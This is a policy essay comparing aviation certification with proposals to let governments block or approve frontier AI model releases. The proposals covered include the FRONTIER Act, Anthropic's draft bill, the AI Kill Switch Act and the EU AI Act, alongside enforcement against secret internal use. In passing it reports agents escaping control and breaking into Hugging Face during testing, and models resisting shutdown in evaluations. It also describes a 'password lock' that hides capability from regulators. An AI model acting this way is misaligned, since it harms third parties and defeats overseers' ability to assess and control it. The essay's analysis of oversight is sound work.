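A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger, and that most of the people who worked on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They gathered documents to support that assumption. An AI developer with a launch date has the same temptation, and can produce extensive documentation for a conclusion it has already reached.

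A certifier that had to start in late 2026 could reasonably ask for a safety case on cyber misuse, rate the safeguards by how many hours of expert attack they withstand, and have the certificate expire after about six months. It could also ask for a safety case on biological misuse, but it would have to accept indirect evidence and leave a wider safety margin. No available test for loss of control could support a certificate, so the certifier could only limit what the model can access, as the FAA limits where an airplane can fly until it has been shown to be controllable.

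## Who would have the power to refuse a release?

No American official has a general power to keep an unsafe frontier model off the market. The FAA can keep a new airliner out of service by not issuing a certificate, because airlines may not carry passengers in it without one. Under nearly every American proposal for AI, by contrast, the developer may release its model unless somebody steps in. The proposals differ over who may step in and how much that person must prove first.

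| Power over a release | Example | What happens if the reviewer thinks the model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Most AI models today | Nobody outside the company has looked |
| Voluntary review | The White House's executive order of June 2026 | The developer can release it anyway |
| Mandatory review without a veto | OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 | The developer can release it anyway, once the tests are over |
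| Veto through a court | Anthropic's draft bill | The government has to persuade a judge |
| Veto by an official | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House | The official can order a halt, which the developer can then challenge |
| Approval in advance | Aircraft type certificates | The developer has to wait until the reviewer is satisfied |

In every row except the last, the model goes out if the reviewer is slow or never looks at it.

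### Reviews that cannot stop a release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

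Trump's case against stronger rules is mainly economic. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him as writing that strong regulation would drive the AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A better argument is that nobody can yet define what counts as passing a test for most of the dangers, so a law passed now could commit the government to bad tests for years. Meanwhile, government testers can learn from voluntary reviews, and a company may show them more if they cannot use what they learn to block a product.

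The drawback of voluntary commitments is that a company can stop cooperating as soon as it has something to hide. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) put online, the coalition complained that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

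OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would make the review compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through the blueprint provision by provision. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the results. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA also had a deadline, but it could refuse a drug within its 60 days.

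OpenAI argues that the federal government has resources no company can match, such as classified intelligence and its own weapons experts. That is a good reason for CAISI to run the tests, but it doesn't explain why CAISI should lack the power to block a model that fails them. The blueprint relies partly on lawsuits. Developers would stay liable for severe harm, and following the rules would not give them blanket protection. A company that ignored a warning from CAISI would probably do badly in court. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the company before it paid the victims.

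### Anthropic and the FAA comparison

In the essay where he compared frontier models to airplanes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. The framework Anthropic published at the same time sets out several ways to do this, none of which requires a developer to wait for approval.

Under the framework, a government agency would read the reports that developers and outside evaluators produce. It could act in four situations:

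- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models "as deployed".

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offers lawmakers optional safeguards against overreach. One would require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies. Another would forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. If the FAA worked under that second rule, an engineer there who thought a wing was too weak could not delay the airplane's approval unless the paperwork was incomplete or someone outside the agency had reached the same conclusion.

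The bill that Anthropic has since drafted is narrower still. Politico first reported it on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Amodei also wanted the power to cover automated AI research, but the reported list does not include it. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block a model.

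These thresholds are high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale. Because the test concerns future risk, Commerce could act before a disaster, but it would have to convince a judge that one was close.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It acknowledges in its framework that there is "much room for debate" about how to block models, and suggests that governments could start with a light version and tighten it as evaluators gain experience. A judge would also offer some protection against an official with a grudge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

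An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that its design is safe, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would make the government show a judge that a model is dangerous. The burden of proof matters more for AI than for aviation because tests of AI models are so poor. If nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a model, whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose.

### The FRONTIER Act

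The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model without going to a judge first. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that he wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a private, federally licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the size and probability of each.

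Weighing a model's expected benefits against its expected harms is a strange standard for a safety law. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. On a simple reading of the standard, the model would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. The FAA does not let Boeing accept a higher chance of a crash in exchange for more ticket sales. The people harmed by a disaster may also not be the ones who benefit from the model, which is why aviation protects the uninvolved public separately.

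A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The bill sets much the same threshold for this as Anthropic's draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

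An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It could also be partial, for instance by cutting off one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard. Partial orders are useful because the alternative is often no order at all.

The bill is weak where a verifier finds a company's safeguards inadequate, but not so bad that catastrophe is imminent. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the problem, and the verifier would give an opinion on the reply. The bill leaves later regulations to decide when the company must correct the problem. In the meantime, the model could stay on sale. The FAA is stricter with aircraft. It will not certify the 777-9 with its old engine seal, although nobody claims that the seal is about to cause a disaster.

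*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, makes a similar complaint about incidents. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody had been hurt, so Commerce would probably have heard about the attack on Hugging Face within days. That is a clear improvement on California's law. But Commerce could do little with the report unless it also showed that something far worse was coming.

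Another commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill for neglecting the office that would run the system. The bill first mentions the official in charge, an Under Secretary for AI Security, in a list of definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult them before issuing an order, but could ignore their advice. The final decision would therefore belong to a member of the president's cabinet, whereas the head of the FAA serves a fixed five-year term.

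### Approval before release

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go furthest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she has not yet turned into a bill. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a license from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority for a charter. Both would have to reapply every ten years. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them.

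Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan because the law already makes companies in banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power accept public conditions before they can operate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed an approval process like the one for drugs. *Certified Safe* makes a similar proposal.

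The best argument for approval in advance is that the developer knows most about its model and has the resources to learn more. If it cannot sell the model until it supplies the evidence, it has a strong reason to produce that evidence quickly. Under a veto, the developer gains by not investigating possible problems, because the government cannot base a refusal on evidence that nobody has collected. But Carpenter and Ezell's objection still applies, because an agency with no reliable test must either refuse every model or approve models for reasons it cannot defend.

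Another problem with Jayapal's plan is that Congress would vote on each large AI company, much as American state legislatures granted bank charters one at a time in the early nineteenth century. That process became notorious for bribery and party favours, which is a good reason to keep legislators out of it. New York replaced it in 1838 with a general law that let anyone who met the conditions open a bank, and national banks now get their charters from a federal agency. Her plan also includes union seats on company boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. People can reasonably want these measures, but they have little to do with whether a model is safe.

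Requiring approval in advance is easiest to justify for publishing a model's weights, because an order to withdraw them later would be useless. A country could require approval for publishing weights and use a veto for models that their developers host.

### Powers already in force

Europe has gone further than the United States. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Act amounts to a veto by an official, subject to appeal in court.

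American states have concentrated on disclosure and checking. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed SB 315, which adds independent audits, and California passed further laws in 2026 on AI auditors and verification. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Khan sees a danger in the timing of such clauses, because Congress can override a state law in a day but CAISI may need years to develop the tests meant to replace it.

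The federal government has also shown that it can stop a model without an AI law and without having to show that the model is unsafe. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June and remained until 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

This episode makes a veto with rules look better. A company that opposes the FRONTIER Act because it dislikes government vetoes must consider that the government already has one, with no 45-day limit and no hearing designed for AI. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a broader clause that would bar every other department and agency from suspending a model at all. Anthropic has an obvious interest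 in that clause, but so would any developer that might be next. The FRONTIER Act's clause would be easier to get around, because an administration could cite another reason for acting, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was a large part of the campaign. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

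These majorities are not enough to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse in early January with the rest of the old Congress's unfinished bills, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan may gain Democratic votes with these changes, but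 she could lose the Republican votes the bill would need to become law.

The Senate's own draft has worse prospects. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have given developers a legal duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would also have let the government block some unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would have moved some of the burden of proof onto the company, as in aviation. But the senators never published a text, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,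 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes it as part of a push for stronger federal oversight. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model. That would be enough time for serious testing of the model's cyber abilities, but not for a laboratory trial of its biological ones.

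Some members of Congress want to go beyond refusing individual releases. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting systems down after release. President Trump is unlikely to sign either bill. He has used the word "hoax" for the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world.

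### Who should do the checking?

Somebody has to examine the model first, no matter who holds the power to refuse its release. Congress could give that work to a government agency, to licensed private evaluators, or to a developer's own staff acting for the government, as Boeing's staff do for the FAA.

A government agency is less likely than a private firm to depend on the companies it examines. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The government has classified intelligence and weapons specialists, but it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and many of the people who understand them. OpenAI's blueprint would fill this gap by having CAISI develop its methods with the developers. Khan thinks the government could instead acquire what it lacks, and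 she warns that a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whichever company knows most.

Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Private firms can pay more than an agency and change their methods faster. But under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its own evaluator, as banks did with the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Both bills try to limit this conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and has Congress's auditors report each year on whether they are.

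A developer that pays its evaluator a flat fee can still hire a different one next year. Better options in Anthropic's June framework include a common industry fund to pay evaluators, public ratings of their work, and random assignment to developers in high-stakes cases. An evaluator assigned at random would gain nothing by being lenient. If Congress chooses private evaluators, it should probably require random assignment.

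The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one mistake could cost more than the firm was worth. The main remaining penalty is losing the licence. A verifier can lose it if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for problems, but it may also tempt them to list every fault they can imagine, which would make the important warnings easy to miss.

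Developers already do most of their own testing and their staff know the models best, so it makes sense to delegate routine work to them, such as repeating a standard set of tests after a small update. Delegation is a poor way to decide how dangerous a model is or whether its safeguards are good enough, because the certification of the 737 MAX failed on that kind of judgement. The FAA could take work back from Boeing and give it to its own engineers, but an AI regulator with few engineers would have to hire more before it could safely delegate anything.

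The most sensible division of work would probably have an agency decide whether to refuse a release, have evaluators it assigns examine the release in detail, and have the developer's staff run tests that the evaluators can repeat.

### Favouritism, delay and new competitors

Whoever can block a product can also punish a company or reward its rivals. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon work four months before it stopped the company's models in June. It may have had sound security reasons both times, but outsiders have no good way to tell. In November, Trump pressed the directors of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to bring back a chief executive who had resigned. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but the FRONTIER Act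 would give the veto to Lutnick's office.

Written findings, time limits and court review protect developers well against an official who blocks a model unfairly, but they do much less about an official who fails to block one that should be blocked. A developer can appeal against an order, but nobody can easily make a friendly Secretary issue one. If models instead need approval before release, a hostile official can hurt a company just by leaving its application undecided. Each design therefore needs a remedy for inaction. Under a veto, the Secretary could be required to publish every verifier's referral, along with the reasons for not acting on it. An approval regime would need a deadline, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision. The court should not be able to order an approval, since that would reward a company for overwhelming the agency with paperwork.

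Delay would do harm even if officials were honest. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could take up nearly all of a new model's time in the lead. Delay would also hurt customers, including those who would have used the model to repair their software. A provisional status like Alder's would reduce the harm, because vetted partners could use the model, and the developer could learn from them, during the review. Amodei, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and so impose burdens that achieve little. This is a reason to confine a veto to a few severe dangers, as he proposes, but it does not show that the developer would weigh those dangers any better, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

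Established companies can also use regulation to keep out new ones. They can afford the lawyers and evaluators, and some of them helped write the proposals. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it catches up with the leaders. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, and the FRONTIER Act does this generously. It would cover only developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and only the very largest of those would need a verifier.

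The exemption could become too broad. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably fall below it already. If a small company trained a dangerous model below the threshold, the Secretary could not use an emergency order to stop its release until Congress passed another law.

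## Could the limits on an experimental model be enforced?

The power to refuse a release is useful only if someone would notice a developer going ahead anyway. The FAA can usually find an aircraft that is breaking its limits, because aircraft are large and have registration numbers painted on their sides. An AI model is a file, and a developer can let thousands of its staff use one without anyone outside the company knowing.

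### How the FAA enforces its limits

Anyone can look up an American aircraft's registration mark in a public register and find its owner and the class of its airworthiness certificate. In most busy airspace, the aircraft must also broadcast its identity and position. On the ground, an FAA inspector can carry out a ramp inspection, asking for the pilot's licence, the airworthiness certificate and the operating limits. An inspector who finds paying passengers in an experimental aircraft can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the strength of its wings.

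The FAA can respond to a violation by proposing a fine or by suspending or revoking a certificate. In an emergency, the suspension or revocation can take effect immediately. Many insurance policies also exclude flights that break the terms of the aircraft's certificate, so an owner who sells rides in violation of those terms may have to pay for a crash personally.

HSToday's *FAA Proposes $1 Million Civil Penalty Against Weathervane Aviation Services* reports that the FAA proposed a $1,001,000 penalty against Weathervane, a small Massachusetts company, for about 1,400 paid flights between New Bedford and the island of Nantucket. The FAA alleged that the company had no air carrier certificate and used unqualified pilots. If that is right, Weathervane flew two airplanes between two public airports about a dozen times a week from May 2016 to August 2018, so unauthorized flights aren't always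 stopped quickly even when they are frequent and public.

The proposed penalty came to $715 a flight, which a few fares might have covered. The FAA has proposed much larger penalties in other cases. AVweb's *FAA Lowers The Legal Boom On Alleged Illegal Charter Flights* reports one of $344,672, or about $21,500 a flight, against Pottco Airlease, an Iowa company, for 16 paid passenger flights.

Fines can also be slow. In December 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed a $15.7 million penalty against Aery Aviation, which had fitted Learjets with equipment for towing banners and targets. According to the FAA, the equipment put the jets in the restricted category, so they could not fly over densely populated areas without a waiver. The flights at issue took place in 2021 and 2022. AIN's *Aery Aviation Fights $15.7M FAA Proposed Civil Penalty* (2026) reports that Aery was still disputing the facts and the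 FAA's jurisdiction in August 2026. A frontier developer would have replaced its model many times in those four years.

Acting against a certificate is faster. JustHelicopters, a trade site, counted eleven major FAA actions against charter, commuter and tour operators between March 2024 and June 2026. Three were emergency actions that withdrew a certificate or grounded an operator. Most of the operators were legitimate companies with certificates they could lose.

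### The AI equivalents

Most of the FAA's tools have some counterpart for AI models, but few of these work as well yet.

| In aviation | Nearest AI equivalent | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration mark | A register of models, with a digital fingerprint of each one's weights | Partial: developers must notify the EU of the most powerful models, and New York's new law registers developers |
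| Aircraft in plain view | Cloud and chip records showing who used how much computing | Companies keep records, but the federal duty to report the largest data centres ended in January 2025 |
| Ramp inspection | Evaluators inside the developer's offices and systems | By agreement in the United States; the European Commission can appoint experts |
| Reports from crews and mechanics | Whistleblower protection | In force in California for some employees; a federal bill has stalled |
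| Suspending a certificate | An order to restrict or withdraw a model | Available in the EU; the United States has only general powers such as export controls |
| Civil penalty | A fine that grows with the developer's revenue | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the EU; only proposed in federal law |
| Insurance | Compulsory cover for catastrophic harm | Some commercial policies exist, but no known US law makes developers buy one |

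Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that New York's register will identify developers but not the systems they use internally. It is closer to a list of airlines than a list of aircraft. California has no register.

Inspection may be the easiest of these tools to copy. US nuclear power stations have government inspectors on site. There are only about five frontier developers, so a regulator could put a permanent team in each for far less than the FAA spends on inspecting aircraft. The team would need access to computer logs as well as the building, since inspectors can't tell which model is running by looking at the servers.

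Insurance is the least promising way to enforce the limits. An insurer can price the risk of a flight because it has decades of claims data. It has no such record for AI catastrophes, and a large enough one could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

### Staying experimental for good

A developer could avoid certification by calling its product experimental for as long as the product was on sale. A home-built aircraft can legally stay experimental indefinitely, but its owner cannot sell seats on it.

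A time limit like the one on a manufacturer's prototype would do little on its own to restrict AI developers. Northgate could slightly retrain Alder in the eleventh month of its 12-month experimental certificate, call it Alder 1.1 and apply for another 12 months. Even without this workaround, the limit might not matter, because customers would probably want a newer model by then. To be effective, the limit would have to cover a whole family of models and be short compared with the time a model stays competitive. To protect slow but honest research, the regulator could still renew a developer's certificate if its tests had made real progress.

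A ban on charging is easier to enforce than a limit on purpose, because payments leave records. The developer could try to hide the price, for instance by giving the experimental model "free" to people who pay for something else. In a similar case in aviation, the FAA (2026) proposed a $336,000 fine in May 2026 against Planet Nine Private Air, a Californian charter company, alleging that it had described 21 passenger charters as general aviation on its flight plans. The company told AIN (2026) that the penalty was a "gross overreach".

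A cap on the number of outside users, or on the computing they may use, would cover both free and paid access. A regulator could use the cloud provider's bills to check compliance with a computing cap.

### Profit without a release

Like Alder's programmers, a developer's staff can use an uncertified model to write code for products already on sale. They can also use it to design the next model. Kwon and Casper note that the developer may also run a version with fewer refusals than the public one, and let it change code or start training runs. The developer may then use better research methods from this work to build every later model, including the certified ones.

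Outsiders would see very little of this, because users, journalists and competitors examine released models, not internal ones. This is partly why *Certified Safe* counts secret deployment among its deep obstacles. Salvador imagines a firm that finishes a training run under the regulator's supervision, then secretly copies the model for its engineers. A firm could also give the regulator a model with a "password lock" that makes it seem less capable unless the user types a secret phrase.

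The law is often unclear about internal use even when nobody hides it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an open question" whether the European law covers internal use. Laws in California and New York do cover it, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines "extensively", a word on which some of the duties depend. Under a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the government could enforce the bill's rules only after a developer had released the system to outsiders.

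*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research group Apollo Research, examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, so regulators might be able to act under existing laws. But a developer could spend years in court arguing for the narrower meaning, so a new law should define internal use.

Salvador's remedies for secret use include hardware that records which model a company trained, identification numbers for models, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing has worked elsewhere. Volkswagen gave American regulators technical-sounding excuses for its diesel emissions until August 2015, when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the cheating software. A secret shared by hundreds of engineers would be hard to keep if any of them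 could report it safely. However, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025, and the committee has not yet met to amend and vote on it.

The strongest deterrent may be that a developer will need approval for its next model. If the regulator catches a company cheating, that company could face slower and stricter reviews while its rivals overtake it. Salvador suggests that Boeing was more willing to mislead the FAA over the 737 MAX because it needs new approvals less often. But this deterrent weakens as internal use becomes more valuable. A developer that expected a secret model to put it years ahead in research might decide it could do without a certificate for a while.

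A complete ban on internal work would give developers a strong reason to cheat. If the regulator instead allowed some use on isolated computers, it could require a log of every model the company runs, identified by its weights. Inspectors could compare the log with the company's computing bills and ask about any large gap. This wouldn't stop a company that falsified both, but doing so would involve more people, any of whom could report it.

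### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) shows how a law can miss a model that is still under test. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order them to restrict or stop the system.

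Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. An unreleased model under test would then be exempt on both counts. DW, the German broadcaster, wrote in July that the bill's mechanism would not stop a product in testing. The text of the bill largely supports both accounts, although an official would have some room to argue otherwise.

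The third-party condition applies more clearly to the company than to the model. A "covered technology" is any AI system, released or not, that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. A "covered entity" is one that operates such technology, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI would presumably qualify through its public models, and the department could then argue that OpenAI's unreleased models are covered too.

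OpenAI could reply that the three conditions all concern "such technology", so a model that no outsider can use does not count. If a court agreed, even a model on general sale would be exempt until the year after it first earned $500 million, and its developer would probably have replaced it by then.

The exclusion for testing is harder to get round. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, must by definition take place in a controlled environment. The department could therefore argue that the red-teaming at OpenAI ended when the agents broke into somebody else's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole evaluation counted as such testing. Anthropic could make the same argument about its own incidents, although one of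 the models involved was already on sale. The department must update the definitions of the covered companies and technology every year, but the bill gives it no power to change the definition of an incident.

The sponsors may not have considered such a case. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Some exclusion for tests is sensible, because evaluators deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and a developer that had to report every time this worked might run fewer tests. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a test affects a computer or account the developer has no permission to use.

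In August, Rep. Ted Lieu cited the hacks by rogue agents as a reason to pass the AI kill switch bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Bill Needs to Be Passed This Year*, 2026). As drafted, the bill might not cover several of those hacks. In late November, a few weeks before it would lapse, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

The bill's fines would also affect companies unequally. They reach up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, either maximum would exceed its daily revenue of about $1.4 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the smaller fine as a running cost. Anthropic's framework proposes penalties that grow with global revenue and repeated violations, which would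 deter the largest developers more effectively.

### Published weights

The Kill Switch Act would do little about published weights. It covers companies that offer a model through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a downloadable file is not clearly any of these. Even if the Act applied, a company that had published its weights could not obey an order to shut the model down, because it would not control the copies others had downloaded. By contrast, the FAA could identify every American operator of the 737 MAX when it grounded the aircraft.

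Enforcement therefore has to happen mostly before publication, and the penalty for publishing without approval must be large enough to deter a company. A fine would be less of a deterrent to a small group with little money, but such a group could not easily have paid to train a frontier model. Someone who steals a model's weights is harder to deter, so the effectiveness of rules about published weights also depends on how well developers guard unpublished ones.

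A regulator would still have some power after an open model was released. The largest open models need several expensive chips, so many users rent access from a hosting company instead of running their own copy. Epoch AI's table of model scores, for example, includes versions of Chinese models run by Fireworks and Together, two American hosts. The government could ban such companies from hosting an uncertified model for the public. That would keep the model away from most ordinary businesses, but not from a criminal gang or a foreign government with its own chips.

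Developers who publish weights would object that openness has benefits a certifier might undervalue. Outside researchers can examine an open model more closely than a hosted one, and its users don't depend on a single company's prices and policies. These benefits are good reasons to approve most open models quickly, but weaker reasons to let a developer decide alone to publish a model with dangerous abilities.

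### Models from other countries

American customers who could not get an uncertified American model might use a foreign one instead. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, though some are American and some foreign models are closed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

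The gap may be wider for the abilities that matter most to a certifier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October finding of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the general gap is almost twice as wide as public tests show. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some hosting companies run open models badly.

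Suppose certification took six months from the day a model was ready. If the gap were four months, a comparable open model would be available to everyone two months before the American one could go on sale. If the gap were seven months, the American model would come out one month before the open one. Certification at this speed would take away most of American developers' lead and delay the public's access to a given ability by only a few months.

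Releasing American models later might slow foreign developers too, a possibility this calculation leaves out. Some companies train their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and Anthropic wants developers to report unauthorised attempts to do this. A model that only vetted partners could use would be harder to copy this way.

Even a few months of restricted access can be useful, because organisations that maintain important software could use the model to fix flaws before attackers had one as good. The same period would help much less against a biological threat, since countries take years to build up vaccine factories and disease surveillance.

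A government could also regulate the users, by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to use only certified models, wherever the models were made. These organisations are easy to find and already have regulators. People who wanted to use a model for crime would ignore the rule, so it would protect the public better from mistakes than from attacks.

### Recognition across borders

Countries faced a similar problem with aircraft and mostly solved it by recognising each other's certificates. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept a visiting aircraft's airworthiness certificate if the issuing country's standards meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. A French airliner can therefore land in New York without an American airworthiness certificate. The pilot of an experimental aircraft must instead get permission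 from each country on the route.

Designs go through a separate process called validation. When Airbus wants to sell a new airliner to American airlines, the FAA issues its own type certificate but relies on EASA for much of the checking, and EASA does the same for Boeing. This saves both agencies from repeating thousands of tests.

Countries have to trust each other's aviation regulators, but they can withdraw that trust. The FAA assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA did its own review before letting the airplane fly again, instead of accepting the FAA's.

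*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries and other jurisdictions, not companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules met a shared standard and were enforced. Each government would still regulate its own developers.

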